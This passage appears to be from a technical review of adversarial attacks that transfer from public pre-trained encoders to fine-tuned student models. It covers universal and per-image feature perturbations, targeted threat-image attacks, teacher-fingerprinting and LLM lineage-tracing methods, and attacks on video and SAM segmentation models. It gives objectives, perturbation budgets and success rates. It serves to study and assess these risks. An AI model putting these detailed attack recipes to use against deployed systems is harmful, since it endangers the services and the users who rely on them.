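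Lei and colleagues' work with threat images is the closest recent retest of Wang and colleagues' targeted attack. It supports the idea that imitation still works when the student keeps its encoder fixed, but it doesn't show whether success still peaks at the last frozen layer. Arakelyan and colleagues didn't test this either, because they compared only training the head and training everything. For modern transformers with some layers frozen and others retrained, the 2018 curves are still a reasonable guess but not an established result.

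## How do attacks work when the student's task is unknown?

An attacker who has only the public encoder can still look for changes to an input that would fool almost any student built on it. Two attacks from 2020 produced such changes, but *Headless Horseman* used the teacher's head, and Rezaei and Liu did not limit the size of the change. Later attacks use only the encoder's features and try to keep the change small.

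### Raising the first layer's activations

Ban and Dong compute one universal perturbation that makes the numbers coming out of the teacher's first layer, its activations, as large as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\|_F^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|_\infty\le 0.05$$

Here f¹(x) is the first layer's output for an image x, and E_x is the average over ImageNet photographs. The squared norm is the sum of the squared activations. The objective contains no label, target image or head. Ban and Dong chose the first layer because fine-tuning changes it least.

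One variant of the attack also raises the second layer's activations. Another adds images of random noise, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on the brightness and contrast of ImageNet photographs:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\|f^{1}(x+\delta)\|_F^2+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\sigma,n}\,\|f^{1}(n+\delta)\|_F^2$$

Each noise image n has a mean μ drawn at random from 0.4 to 0.6 and a standard deviation σ from 0.05 to 0.1, on a 0-to-1 pixel scale. The constant λ sets the weight of the noise images.

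The table gives the students' average error over ten tasks, which includes images they would have misclassified without an attack. The last column shows results for the stronger of the two generic universal attacks.

| Teacher | First layer | First two layers | First layer with noise images | UAPEPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 66.89% | 71.90% | 72.20% | 59.34% |
| ResNet-50 | 71.16% | 72.64% | 77.80% | 69.28% |
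| ViT-B/16, pre-trained with MAE | 94.00% | 94.42% | 95.30% | 66.95% |

As with the ResNet-50 average corrected earlier, the paper's average for the first two layers of ResNet-101 is printed as 67.10%, but the ten results in that row average 71.90%. With the corrected figure, adding a second layer helps almost as much as adding noise.

The generic attack did much better on some tasks than it did on average. On CIFAR10, the noise version caused 14.60% error on the ResNet-101 student and UAPEPGD caused 61.65%. On the ResNet-50 student, they caused 55.03% and 87.84%. An attacker who doesn't know the task can't tell in advance whether it is one on which the attack does better.

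The dataset names above the columns may also be wrong in places. For the transformer, the paper reports 98.96% error on STL10, which has ten equally sized classes, so a student that gave every image the same label would be wrong only 90% of the time. Zheng and colleagues later ran the same attack, with a slightly smaller budget, on a fully fine-tuned MAE student and got 89.86% error on STL10. If the columns are only in the wrong order, the averages and the comparisons within each column still hold.

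Ban and Dong explain their results with "gradient alignment", the average cosine between the gradients from two successive images while the attacker computes the perturbation. A value near 1 means that both images change the perturbation in nearly the same direction. On ResNet-101, their first-layer attack had an alignment of 0.61, while UAP, the original universal perturbation, had 0.0018. UAP caused a much higher error rate on ImageNet, 88.14% against 37.44%, but a lower one on the students.

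They conclude that high alignment makes an attack transfer to students. The evidence is thin, because the correlation depends on their own attack. Among the other seven attacks, the correlation is slightly negative. UAPEPGD has the lowest alignment of any attack, yet it causes the second-highest error on the students.

More fine-tuning doesn't necessarily weaken the attack. In one test on STL10, after five passes over its training data, the student had 95.38% accuracy on clean images and 55.02% on perturbed ones. By the nineteenth pass, clean accuracy had risen to about 97%, but accuracy on perturbed images had fallen to 28.96%. Longer training usually moves the student's weights further from the teacher's, so distance in weights can't explain this result.

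### Training a network to produce the perturbation

Zhou and colleagues call their method AdvEncoder. It also produces a single perturbation for all images, but a second neural network, the generator, creates it from a fixed list of random numbers. The attacker adds the result to images from any convenient collection, runs them through the public encoder, and adjusts the generator's weights to reduce a loss with three parts:

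$$L = L_{\text{adv}} - 5\,\|H(x')-H(x)\|_2+\|x'-x\|_2$$

The middle term rewards changes to fine detail, since H is a filter that keeps only edges and texture. Zhou and colleagues added this term because networks rely heavily on texture, so changing it is likely to change the answer. The last term keeps the perturbation small, and the attacker also clips the perturbation to 10 of 255 levels.

The adversarial part compares the altered image x′_i with its original x_i and with other images x_j:

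$$L_{\text{adv}}=\log\frac{\exp\big(S(g(x'_i),g(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp\big(S(g(x'_i),g(x_j))/\tau\big)}$$

S is cosine similarity, g is the encoder, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. The loss falls as the altered image becomes less like its original and more like the other images.

Zhou and colleagues shift an image's features a long way because a small shift may no longer fool the model once its head is replaced. When they plotted the features of images altered by UAP, some that had left their class in the encoder were on the correct side of the student's decision boundary. A large perturbation budget doesn't solve this on its own, since a perturbation can also move an image within its own class's region.

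The tests used encoders from fourteen self-supervised methods, each pre-trained once on CIFAR10 and once on ImageNet. The attacker used images from CIFAR10 or ImageNet against four student tasks, and average success ranged from 61.02% to 88.35% depending on the encoder. A visible patch covering 3% of the image did better, with averages between 77.67% and 94.67%. An attacker could print such a patch and stick it on an object, though it isn't a small change in the usual sense.

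Zhou and colleagues don't define "attack success rate" precisely. It probably doesn't count every error, because one rival attack scored 6.76% on a student that already misclassified 37.51% of unaltered images, so their percentages aren't directly comparable with Ban and Dong's.

The AdvEncoder paper's own comparison used six ImageNet encoders, with STL10 as the student's task and CIFAR10 as the attacker's images. AdvEncoder averaged 56.3%. UAP averaged 45.8%, better than the best version of Ban and Dong's attack, which reached 42.3%. UAPEPGD, the stronger generic attack in Ban and Dong's tests, reached only 19.6%.

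The reversal may have two causes. First, the attacker had small CIFAR10 pictures instead of the ImageNet photographs used to pre-train the encoders, and Zhou and colleagues criticise the first-layer attack for depending on the pre-training data. Second, the students in their main tests appear to have kept the encoder frozen. If so, every encoder layer stayed unchanged, and the first layer's stability gave the attack no advantage.

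Zhou and colleagues also took encoders pre-trained with one method, MoCo v2+, fully fine-tuned them for four tasks, and report that the attack remained highly effective. Results might differ for the other thirteen pre-training methods. Besides harming classification, the attack reduced the precision of one encoder's top ten results from 81.03% to 23.26% in a search for similar STL10 photographs.

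### Tailoring the change and choosing the layer

The Downstream Transfer Attack of Zheng and colleagues creates a separate perturbation for each image. They designed it for vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token. The attack lowers the average cosine similarity between the tokens of the original and altered images at some layer k:

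$$\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}\cos\big(f^{k}(x)_t,\,f^{k}(x')_t\big)$$

T is the set of tokens. A ViT-Base model has 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers. Joining them would give one vector of 151,296 numbers, and Zheng and colleagues argue that cosines between such long vectors tend towards the same value. Averaging the cosines of individual tokens also gives every token equal weight, however large its numbers are. In their tests, averaging worked slightly better than joining in most cases.

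The attacker lowers this cosine similarity with PGD, which can change each pixel value by up to 10 of 255 levels and starts from a random point within that range. The random start is necessary because the original image's similarity with itself is 1, the maximum, so the gradient there is zero and gives PGD no direction to move in.

The layer on which the attack works best varies between encoders, and Zheng and colleagues search for it using the teacher alone:

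1. Attack the first layer for three steps. If the average cosine falls below 0.25, keep the result and stop.
2. Otherwise, start again and attack all the layers from one third of the way up to the top. In a 12-layer model, these are layers 4 to 12.
3. Rank these layers by their final cosine and select the four lowest.
4. Start again and attack only those four layers together.

This method takes at most three runs per image, compared with twelve for testing every layer separately. It works because attacking the upper layers together ranks them in much the same order as attacking them one by one. In a test on fully fine-tuned CIFAR10 students, a lower cosine in the teacher was also associated with more errors in the student, so the attacker can roughly measure progress without querying the student.

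The next table gives the average error over ten tasks and three kinds of pre-training (MAE, DINO and AugReg). NRDM is an earlier attack that distorts the features of each image at one fixed layer.

| How the developer adapted the teacher | No attack | Downstream Transfer Attack | NRDM | Universal first-layer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 14.2% | 93.11% | 82.49% | 50.72% |
| LoRA | 14.2% | 95.22% | 85.81% | 63.22% |
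| AdaptFormer | 16.1% | 95.32% | 92.53% | 66.50% |

The attack did severe damage under every kind of fine-tuning. These rates somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve, because Zheng and colleagues tuned every attack's settings and reported the best results. An attacker without access to the student couldn't choose settings that way.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that parameter-efficient fine-tuning leaves students more vulnerable than full fine-tuning does. For their own attack, the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning is only about two points, and almost all of it comes from the DINO teacher. Most of the DINO gap comes from one task, SVHN, where error was 37.09% after full fine-tuning and 78.00% after LoRA. With the AugReg teacher, the fully fine-tuned students did slightly worse than the LoRA ones. Results from the universal attack support the conclusion more broadly, but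 the difference is too uneven to treat LoRA as a reliable sign of extra risk.

Knowing the test image in advance didn't always help the attacker. On fully fine-tuned students with the MAE teacher, the universal perturbation produced 94.74% error and the attack tailored to each image produced 94.77%. NRDM, which also tailors its perturbation to each image, produced only 71.41%, so the choice of layer mattered more than the tailoring. Against an MAE student behind a camera, an attacker who must prepare one pattern beforehand may do almost as well as one who can tailor the attack to each image.

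Zheng and colleagues also tested models of different sizes. Their attack caused an average error of 75.25% on four tasks against ViT-Large, compared with 88.25% against ViT-Base. But the ViT-Base results on three of the four tasks differ from the main results for what should be the same model, so the effect of size is uncertain.

### Aiming at a threat image

None of these attacks lets the attacker choose the student's answer. Lei and colleagues add this in their 2026 attack by making every altered image resemble a chosen threat image inside the encoder. They train a generator G that takes an image x and returns a perturbation made for it, so x′ = x + G(x). The training loss is

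$$L = 2\,\|E(x')-E(x_t)\|_2+\|x'-x\|_2$$

where E is the encoder and x_t the threat image. Lei and colleagues describe this as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but its central idea is the feature imitation of 2018, applied at the encoder's output. The generator does make the attack faster to reuse. The 2018 attacker had to run a separate optimisation for each pair of images, while a trained generator needs one pass for each new image.

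Lei and colleagues tested every combination of three attacker collections and three student tasks on students with frozen encoders. In seven of the nine combinations, the student gave an average of more than 93% of altered images the threat image's label. If the student spread its answers evenly over ten classes, about 10% would get that label by chance.

They replaced the generator with a single fixed perturbation to test whether each image needs its own. When the attacker's images were animal photographs, the average rate fell from nearly 100% to 34.94% on CIFAR10, 76.08% on STL10 and 9.13% on the animal task. A fixed perturbation can therefore sometimes steer a student to a chosen image's label, but not reliably, because different source images need to move in different directions to reach the same target.

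The choice of distance also mattered. When Lei and colleagues replaced L2 distance with cosine distance, the attack's success rate was 100% on some encoders and 0% on others. Cosine distance ignores the length of a feature vector, but a head with constant terms can give different labels to two vectors that differ only in length. An untargeted attack can still work, because turning the features far enough usually causes an error.

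Fine-tuning the encoder offered the students little protection. Lei and colleagues fine-tuned six encoders for STL10, and five of them still gave the threat image's label to at least 97.71% of altered images, whichever collection the attacker used. The sixth, pre-trained with ReSSL, gave that label to 70.65% of altered images when the attacker used CIFAR10, compared with 98.93% when the encoder was frozen.

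They attribute the small effect to the encoders already being close to convergence and barely changing during fine-tuning, but they don't report how much the weights or features changed. All six encoders were small networks pre-trained on CIFAR10, which has nearly the same classes as STL10, so there was probably little new to learn. Fine-tuning on a very different task could change a student much more, as it probably did with the 2018 flower student.

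The method also worked on CLIP with a frozen encoder, where success ranged from 67.67% to 100% across the nine combinations. But the size of the perturbations is hard to judge, because the paper limits them to ε without giving its value and relies partly on the loss to keep them faint. When Lei and colleagues raised the weight on matching the threat image from 2 to 5, the perturbations became visible.

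### Why shallow layers suit disruption but not imitation

Ban and Dong got their best results at the first layer, while the 2018 imitation attack almost never worked at shallow layers. The two results are compatible because the attacks have different goals. An imitating attacker has to reproduce one particular image's features, while an attacker who only wants an error can disturb the features in any way that later layers can't correct.

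The first layer of an image network is simple enough to show this with algebra. Leaving out constant terms and the step that removes negative values, it multiplies the image by a matrix W. To imitate a target x_t starting from a source x_s, the attacker needs

$$W(x_s+\delta)=Wx_t\quad\Rightarrow\quad W\delta=W(x_t-x_s)$$

The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, and each takes 27 numbers as input (a 3-by-3 square of pixels in three colours). With 64 outputs for every 27 inputs, the layer can preserve nearly everything in the image. If it loses nothing, the only perturbation that exactly reproduces the target's output at this layer is δ = x_t − x_s, which replaces the source image with the target. At a pixel where the two images differ by 100 levels, a perturbation budget of 13 levels can close only 13% of the gap.

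For Ban and Dong's attack, the sum of squared activations becomes

$$\|W(x+\delta)\|^2=\|Wx\|^2+2\,(Wx)\cdot(W\delta)+\|W\delta\|^2$$

The last term doesn't depend on the image. An attacker can choose one δ that makes it large and add that δ to every picture, so a universal perturbation suits this layer. For example, an edge filter gives a value near zero on a patch of clear sky, but adding a small pattern that matches the filter makes it respond as if there were an edge. When Ban and Dong plotted the features of a car photograph, the perturbation raised the activations everywhere and hid the tyres and lamps the student had learned to rely on.

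If fine-tuning leaves the first layer's weights W nearly unchanged, the student's first layer produces almost the same false activations as the teacher's and passes them to the later layers. Those layers may differ from the teacher's, but the developer trained them on images without the adversarial perturbation.

Imitation gets easier in deeper layers because they discard much of this detail. Lei and colleagues could therefore target the output of a frozen encoder.

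Ban and Dong have some direct evidence that disrupting a student depends partly on attacking features that survive fine-tuning. They divided each encoder into five blocks and attacked one block at a time. Attacking the middle blocks worked best on ImageNet, but attacking the lowest block worked best on the fine-tuned students. The students also classified different kinds of images from those in ImageNet, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

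### The weakest layer depends on pre-training

A layer that changes little during fine-tuning isn't necessarily the best one to attack, since the most vulnerable layers were shallow for MAE, in the middle for DINO and deep for AugReg. Zheng and colleagues suggest that MAE depends on shallow features because it learns to reconstruct hidden parts of an image, while DINO and AugReg learn to group similar images using deeper features.

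Ban and Dong's main experiments used two ResNets and only one transformer as teachers, and the transformer had been pre-trained with MAE. They therefore based their advice to attack the lowest layers partly on a teacher that is especially vulnerable there. Their attack was much less effective on the other transformers that Zheng and colleagues tried.

Zheng and colleagues suggest that older supervised models are weakest in their middle and deep layers, and newer self-supervised ones in their shallow layers. Their results don't fit this pattern well, since DINO is self-supervised but weakest in the middle. AugReg's weakest layers also depend on the measurement. The last two layers had the lowest cosines on CIFAR10 images, but attacks on the middle layers caused more errors on average across the ten tasks.

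At layer 8, the teacher's and student's features were also more alike for altered images than for unaltered ones. The disturbance can therefore survive fine-tuning in the middle of a network, even though the weights there change more than those at the bottom.

A developer testing a student against these attacks should therefore try attacking several layers of its teacher. For the fully fine-tuned DINO students, attacking only the first layer produced an error rate of 23%, about 11 points above the rate with no attack, while the attack that searched for the weakest layers produced an error rate of 88%.

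## Can an attacker find out which teacher a student was built on?

An attack on a teacher's features works only if the attacker has the right teacher. If the developer trained only the student's head, an attacker can usually identify the teacher with a few hundred queries, and can sometimes look it up. Retraining the copied layers makes identification harder but doesn't reliably prevent it.

### An image that leaves only the biases

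In 2018, Wang and colleagues published a way to check a list of candidate teachers one at a time. A student with a frozen encoder and a single-layer head computes its raw scores as

$$S(x)=W_N\,T_{N-1}(x)+B_N$$

T_{N−1}(x) is the feature vector for an image x, W_N is the head's weights, and B_N is its biases, one constant for each label. For each candidate teacher, the attacker uses the same optimisation as in feature imitation, but with a vector of zeros as the target, to make a fingerprint image whose features in that teacher are as close to zero as possible. If the student was built on that teacher, the weights are multiplied by features that are almost zero, so the student's output is close to B_N. The same image is unlikely to produce features near zero in any other teacher.

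The attacker can recognise the biases because they are nearly equal, which makes the student's output unusually even. Wang and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of wealth. For n label probabilities, it is

$$G=\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}|p_i-p_j|$$

The coefficient is 0 if all labels are equally likely and (n−1)/n if one of the n labels has all the probability. With three labels, biases of 0.02, 0 and −0.01 give a coefficient of about 0.007. Scores of 8, 1 and 0, as in a confident answer, give 0.67, which is almost the maximum.

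The experiment used seven students, each with a different teacher and a frozen encoder.

| What the students received | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| A feature vector set to zero by hand | Below 0.011 |
| 100 ordinary test images | 0.648 to 0.999, with a median of 0.941 |
| Fingerprint images for the right teacher | At most 0.058 |
| Fingerprint images for a wrong teacher | At least 0.443 |

The median for ordinary images matches the value that a student with 17 labels gives when it puts all its probability on one label (16/17, or 0.941). Five of the students had 17 labels. The last two rows are averages over ten fingerprint images per candidate. Wang and colleagues suggest a cut-off of 0.1, and the values for the wrong teachers are well above it.

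The test also distinguished the 2015 and 2016 releases of InceptionV3, which have the same architecture but different weights. The coefficient was below 0.075 when the release matched and above 0.751 when it didn't.

The test failed on the traffic sign and flower students, whose developers had retrained some or all of the copied layers. Their coefficients were always above 0.839, even with the right teacher. An attacker who gets high values for every candidate therefore can't tell whether the teacher is missing from the list or the student has changed too much. Wang and colleagues expect the imitation attack to be less effective in both cases, so the attacker could look for an easier victim. But a failed test is weak evidence that a student is safe, since their attack worked on the fully fine-tuned ants-and-bees classifier. They don't report whether the fingerprint test identified that classifier's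 teacher.

### When the student returns only a label

The Gini test needs a score for every label, so a service can block it by returning only the top label. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) presents a test for that case. The attacker has the candidate teachers' weights, some public photographs and the student's input format, but knows nothing about the student's training data.

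For a photograph x and a candidate encoder F, the attacker generates a second image with nearly the same features:

$$x'=\arg\min_{\tilde{x}}\;\|F(\tilde{x})-F(x)\|_2$$

This is feature imitation with no limit on the visible change, and the result often looks like abstract noise. The attacker then submits both images. A student built on F will usually give them the same label, while a student built on another teacher is less likely to. After testing many pairs, the attacker picks the candidate with the largest share of matching labels. If no candidate reaches 30%, or 75% for a student with two labels, the attacker concludes that none of them is the teacher.

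Chen and colleagues tested 126 students with frozen encoders, built from seven teachers for six tasks. Two of the teachers were AlexNet models from different organisations.

| Image pairs per candidate | Total queries for seven candidates | Students whose teacher the attack identified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 39.68% |
| 5 | 70 | 84.13% |
| 10 | 140 | 95.24% |
| 50 | 700 | 100% |

The query counts are slightly higher than necessary. An attacker who uses the same 50 photographs for every candidate can submit each photograph just once, which reduces 700 queries to 400. The attacker can also reuse the pairs on other students.

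The 100% figure assumes that the true teacher is on the list. When Chen and colleagues left GoogLeNet off the list, the attack returned a wrong teacher for five of 18 GoogLeNet students. It also returned a teacher for five of 36 models that had none. A wrong answer would do an attacker little harm, but it could be serious for an owner who uses the test to accuse someone of copying.

Students with few labels are harder to trace because their answers often match by chance. Cat-and-dog classifiers built on VGG16 gave matching labels to between 66% and 86% of the pairs made for VGG19. For students with 100 labels, the range was 4% to 13%.

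The choice of photographs matters for a similar reason. When the attacker started from random noise instead, accuracy was only 65.08% with 100 pairs, because students tended to give all the noise images the same label. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stricter rule, which ignores matching pairs with the most common label and requires at least seven other matches. Only 41 of the 126 results from random noise passed, but all 41 were correct.

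The main tests also assume that the attacker knows how many of the teacher's layers the developer copied. Without that knowledge, the attack still identified all 126 teachers when the developer dropped the last block of layers, but only 83 when the developer dropped the last two. An image matched at a shallow layer looks much like the original photograph, so students of other teachers often give both images the same label too.

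Accuracy generally fell as developers fine-tuned more of the copied layers. The evidence was weakest for ResNet18, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet121, which use batch normalisation to rescale internal values with a running mean and variance. Fine-tuning updates these statistics as well as the weights. When Chen and colleagues lowered the learning rate to train four or five blocks, accuracy sometimes rose again. That fits the earlier finding that the number of trainable layers matters less than how far the student moves from its teacher.

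### Candidates available only through an API

Some companies sell access to an encoder without publishing its weights. *Pre-trained Encoder Inference* (Fu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that this access can be enough to identify a student's teacher. The attacker also generates images whose features match a photograph's, but estimates each gradient by sending slightly different images to the encoder and comparing the feature vectors it returns.

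This takes a million queries per candidate, at an estimated cost of about $100. Those queries go to the encoder's provider, so the student's owner never sees them. The student receives only ten photographs in total, plus 50 generated images per candidate, or 310 images for six candidates.

The attack identified the encoder in 16 of 18 image classifiers with frozen encoders and returned no result for the other two. It also identified the correct vision encoder out of seven for LLaVA-1.5-13B, a model that answers questions about images.

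Some of these identifications rest on very little evidence. Fu and colleagues accept a candidate if its score is more than 1.7 standard deviations above the average for all candidates. But when five of six candidates tie and the sixth scores higher, the sixth is always 2.04 standard deviations above the average, however small its lead. For a food classifier built on CLIP, the right encoder was accepted because it had one match in 50 images and the others had none.

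The same rule can pick the wrong encoder. Fu and colleagues claim in their introduction that the attack never does this, but it did in one of the six tests where they had removed the right encoder from the list. The scores for that student suggest that a single chance match caused the error.

### Tracing fine-tuned language models

Recent work on tracing mostly concerns language models. It is usually meant to help owners enforce licences or help auditors find models with inherited flaws, but an attacker could use many of its methods. The methods also work on models whose weights have changed, whereas the image experiments used frozen encoders.

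Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same random prompts to the student, the candidate teachers and a set of unrelated models, then compare the first token (a word or part of one) that each returns. They identify a candidate as the teacher if it agrees with the student significantly more often than every other model does. On two collections with over 600 models from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, 90–95% of the teachers the test identified were correct, and it found 80–90% of the true teacher–student pairs. The test used 3,000 prompts per model, or about 500 when the tester chose prompts on which the candidates disagreed.

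Those results may not hold if the models receive prompts in different formats. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) retested the method using plain text for the original pre-trained models and, often, a chat format for their descendants. The method did no better than chance. When every model received plain text, it ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 98.8% of the time. An attacker who has the candidate's weights can usually choose its prompt format, but may not be able to choose the student's.

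Zhang, Safronov and Martin avoid much of this problem by using multiple-choice questions. They select 40 that the candidate teacher confidently and consistently gets wrong, choosing an answer that an unrelated model rarely gives. A student that makes the same unusual mistakes probably inherited them. They ask each question with its options in several orders, so the test takes about 160 queries, plus some to choose a prompt format. The test detected 87.8% of related pairs, including pairs with fine-tuned, merged or compressed models, at a threshold that wrongly linked 1% of unrelated pairs.

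A student's teacher may itself be someone else's fine-tuned version of an earlier model. In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the whole family tree from the probability each model gives to supplied text. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the training examples, and models later built on the fine-tuned one keep part of that increase. The method found the correct parent 74% of the time, compared with roughly 17% by chance in most of the trees. The tester must have every model in the tree and know the possible fine-tuning tasks. Reaching 74% also requires some of the actual training examples. An auditor might meet these conditions, but an outside attacker usually wouldn't.

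*Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* describes another method, which requires full access to the candidate teacher but only queries to the student. The table compares what each method requires.

| Method | Access to the candidate teachers | Access to the student |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Weights | Scores for all labels |
| Chen and colleagues | Weights | Top label |
| Fu and colleagues | Feature vectors | Top label, or text for LLaVA |
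| Nikolić and colleagues | Generated text | Generated text |
| Zhang, Safronov and Martin | Scores for the next token | Generated text |
| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) | Weights | Token probabilities, or generated text alone |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities of supplied text | The same, and the possible fine-tuning tasks |

Other methods compare the two models' weights. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes an owner who first compares the models' behaviour through queries, then requests the weights through legal channels. An attacker can't make that request, and one who already had the student's weights could attack the student directly.

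Query-based evidence is less certain. *Ghost in the Transformer* (2025) notes that both randomness in generated text and deliberate paraphrasing can disturb it. Neither Nikolić and colleagues nor Zhang, Safronov and Martin tested developers who were trying to hide the teacher, so their success rates apply only to ordinary development.

### Tutorials, model cards and short lists

An attacker may not need any of these tests if the developer followed a public tutorial. In 2018, the sample code in Google Cloud ML's tutorial had no setting for changing the teacher, and PyTorch's repository offered only six teachers for image classification. Wang and colleagues also point out that Google advertised customers who had used its transfer learning service, which could help an attacker find a victim and its likely teacher.

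On sites such as Hugging Face, a developer can name the base model on the model card, the page that describes the model. Ogawa and colleagues note that this entry is optional and unverified. This is a much bigger problem for an auditor than for an attacker, who can treat the entry as a first guess and test it.

Licences can expose the teacher in two ways. If a licence requires the developer to credit the original model, an attacker can read the credit and download that model. If a licence restricts commercial use or modification, the owner has a reason to build and publish tracing tools, which an attacker could also use. The code for *Stemma* and for the attacks by Chen and colleagues and by Fu and colleagues is already public.

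Even without documentation, the list of plausible teachers may be short. Fu and colleagues argue that services tend to use encoders from a few reputable companies. This seems reasonable for general image classifiers, but less so for a specialised field such as medical imaging, where a developer might start from an obscure model.

### How much protection secrecy gives

If a student uses a popular encoder with frozen weights, its developer should assume that an attacker can identify the teacher. Hiding the confidence scores blocks the 2018 test but not the later ones. Limiting queries helps more, but the label-only test was 84% accurate with just 70 queries, and an attacker may be able to spread the queries over several accounts.

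An attacker who can retry may also skip identifying the teacher. Suppose there are seven plausible teachers, and an imitation image made with the right one works 92.6% of the time, as it did on the face student. The attacker can make one image with each teacher and submit all seven, with at least a 92.6% chance that one succeeds.

Keeping the teacher secret matters more if the system locks after a few failures and the attacker can't test it beforehand. With three attempts and seven equally likely teachers, the chance of success falls to about 40%, assuming that images made with a wrong teacher never work. The chance rises again if a tutorial makes one teacher much more likely than the others.

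Heavy retraining can hide an image model's teacher, but it often also weakens the attack. Ordinary fine-tuning of a language model usually leaves the student similar enough to its teacher that a query-based test can identify the teacher, so a developer can't assume that fine-tuning alone has hidden it.

If the teacher is private and nobody outside the company can download it or query its encoder, an attacker who learns its name still can't compute features with it. The secrecy of the teacher's weights and outputs then protects the student, but that protection ends if the company later publishes the model or sells access to it.

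## Do the findings hold for text, video and segmentation models?

Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers. In video and segmentation, attacks on a public encoder's features also damage models built on it, even when fine-tuning has changed the encoder. Most of these studies only compare one feature attack with another, so how much worse a generic attack would do is less clear.

### Video models

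Temporal action detection finds which actions occur in a long video and when each starts and ends. Lu and colleagues attacked four detectors built on VideoMAE, a public encoder that learns by reconstructing hidden parts of videos. Three keep the encoder frozen, and the fourth, AdaTAD, fine-tunes it. The attacker has VideoMAE's weights and the video, but knows nothing about the detector's task or training data. The attacker can change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 levels.

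The table gives mean average precision on the THUMOS14 dataset. This score, out of 100, measures how well the detected actions and their times match the true ones.

| Attack on VideoMAE | ActionFormer (frozen) | TriDet (frozen) | DyFaDet (frozen) | AdaTAD (fine-tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.40 | 49.85 | 49.85 | 53.17 |
| I-FGSM | 7.59 | 6.94 | 8.29 | 21.08 |
| BSR | 46.11 | 46.99 | 50.30 | 52.50 |
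| Lu and colleagues' attack, with momentum | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 4.07 |

I-FGSM repeats the FGSM step, here to push the encoder's features away from their original values, so it isn't a generic attack on labels. It left the frozen detectors with about 15% of their original scores and AdaTAD with 40%. This fits the image results, in which changes to the encoder often weakened an attack, although AdaTAD also differs from the other detectors in design.

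Lu and colleagues add two terms to the basic feature attack. The first makes each altered frame's features less like those of its original and more like those of other frames. The second makes neighbouring frames look unrelated to the encoder:

$$\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\big(1-\cos(z_t,z_{t+1})\big)$$

T is the number of frames, and z_t is the feature vector of altered frame t. This second term contributes little, although the paper stresses the importance of time. Adding it to I-FGSM lowered the detectors' average score from 10.98 to 9.90, while adding the first term lowered it to 4.00.

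### Segmentation and the lack of a single label

A segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker has no single answer to flip. Researchers instead measure how much the predicted regions, or masks, get worse. One common measure is the Dice score. For a predicted mask A and a true mask B, it is

$$\text{Dice}=\frac{2\,|A\cap B|}{|A|+|B|}$$

If both masks cover 1,000 pixels and share 800, the score is 0.8. If the average falls from 0.8 to 0.4, every mask's score may have halved, or half the masks may have failed completely. These outcomes could affect a user very differently.

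Most work on segmentation attacks concerns the Segment Anything Model (SAM), a public model that takes an image and a prompt, such as a point or a box, and returns a mask. An encoder turns the image into features, and a small decoder then combines them with the prompt. *Attack-SAM* (2023) attacked the whole model using one prompt, then tested the altered image with other prompts. The attack removed more masks when it used more prompts to create the image. An attack on the encoder doesn't have to account for different prompts, because the encoder's features don't depend on them.

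In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models*, Xia, Yang and colleagues (2024) attacked fine-tuned models whose developers had adapted SAM's encoder with LoRA or adapters and trained a new decoder. The attacker has SAM, ordinary photographs and the image to be altered, but not the fine-tuned model or its training data. The basic attack changes each pixel by at most 10 levels to move the encoder's final features as far as possible from their original values. On a model that outlines organs in CT scans, it cut the average Dice score from 81.88 to 40.83 out of 100. Xia and colleagues' own attack cut it to 5.22.

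Their main improvement is to prepare for fine-tuning. Let D_i be the change that the perturbation causes in the output of the encoder's block i. With m blocks, the basic attack maximises the size of D_m. Xia and colleagues maximise

$$\left\|D_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i D_i\right\|$$

The ε_i are random noise that represents the unknown changes fine-tuning makes to each block. Lu and colleagues' later theorem about mismatched gradients uses the same reasoning. Adding this noise alone lowered the CT student's score from 40.83 to 6.34. Starting from a universal perturbation, the other part of their method, lowered the score only to 37.54.

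The improvement nearly disappeared on photographs of camouflaged animals. On one dataset, the basic attack lowered the similarity between predicted and true masks from 0.883 to 0.372, and the full attack to 0.360. Xia and colleagues attribute this to the photographs' close resemblance to SAM's training images. That is plausible, but the CT student also used LoRA and a smaller encoder, while the camouflage student used adapters, so the kind of image may not explain the whole difference.

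With dense outputs, a large relative change in error can also sound worse than it is. The full attack raised a shadow-detection student's error rate from 1.43% to 12.46%. This rate weights shadow and non-shadow areas equally, so random guessing would give 50%. The student became much less accurate but still classified most of both areas correctly.

### A whole-model attack on SAM

*SAM Encoder Breach by Adversarial Simplicial Complex Triggers Downstream Model Failures* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to comparing generic attacks with teacher-aware ones. It uses Attack-SAM, which targets the whole model's masks, and several attacks on the encoder alone, all with the same budget of 10 levels.

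| Student's task | Measure | No attack | Attack-SAM | Basic encoder attack | Qin and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding shadows | Error rate | 1.01% | 1.43% | 3.01% | 13.23% |
| Finding camouflaged objects | Mask similarity | 0.847 | 0.658 | 0.372 | 0.316 |
| Mapping roads in satellite images | Recall | 67.9% | 47.1% | 34.1% | 20.0% |
| Segmenting objects named in text | Average precision | 51.3% | 46.4% | 42.1% | 28.9% |

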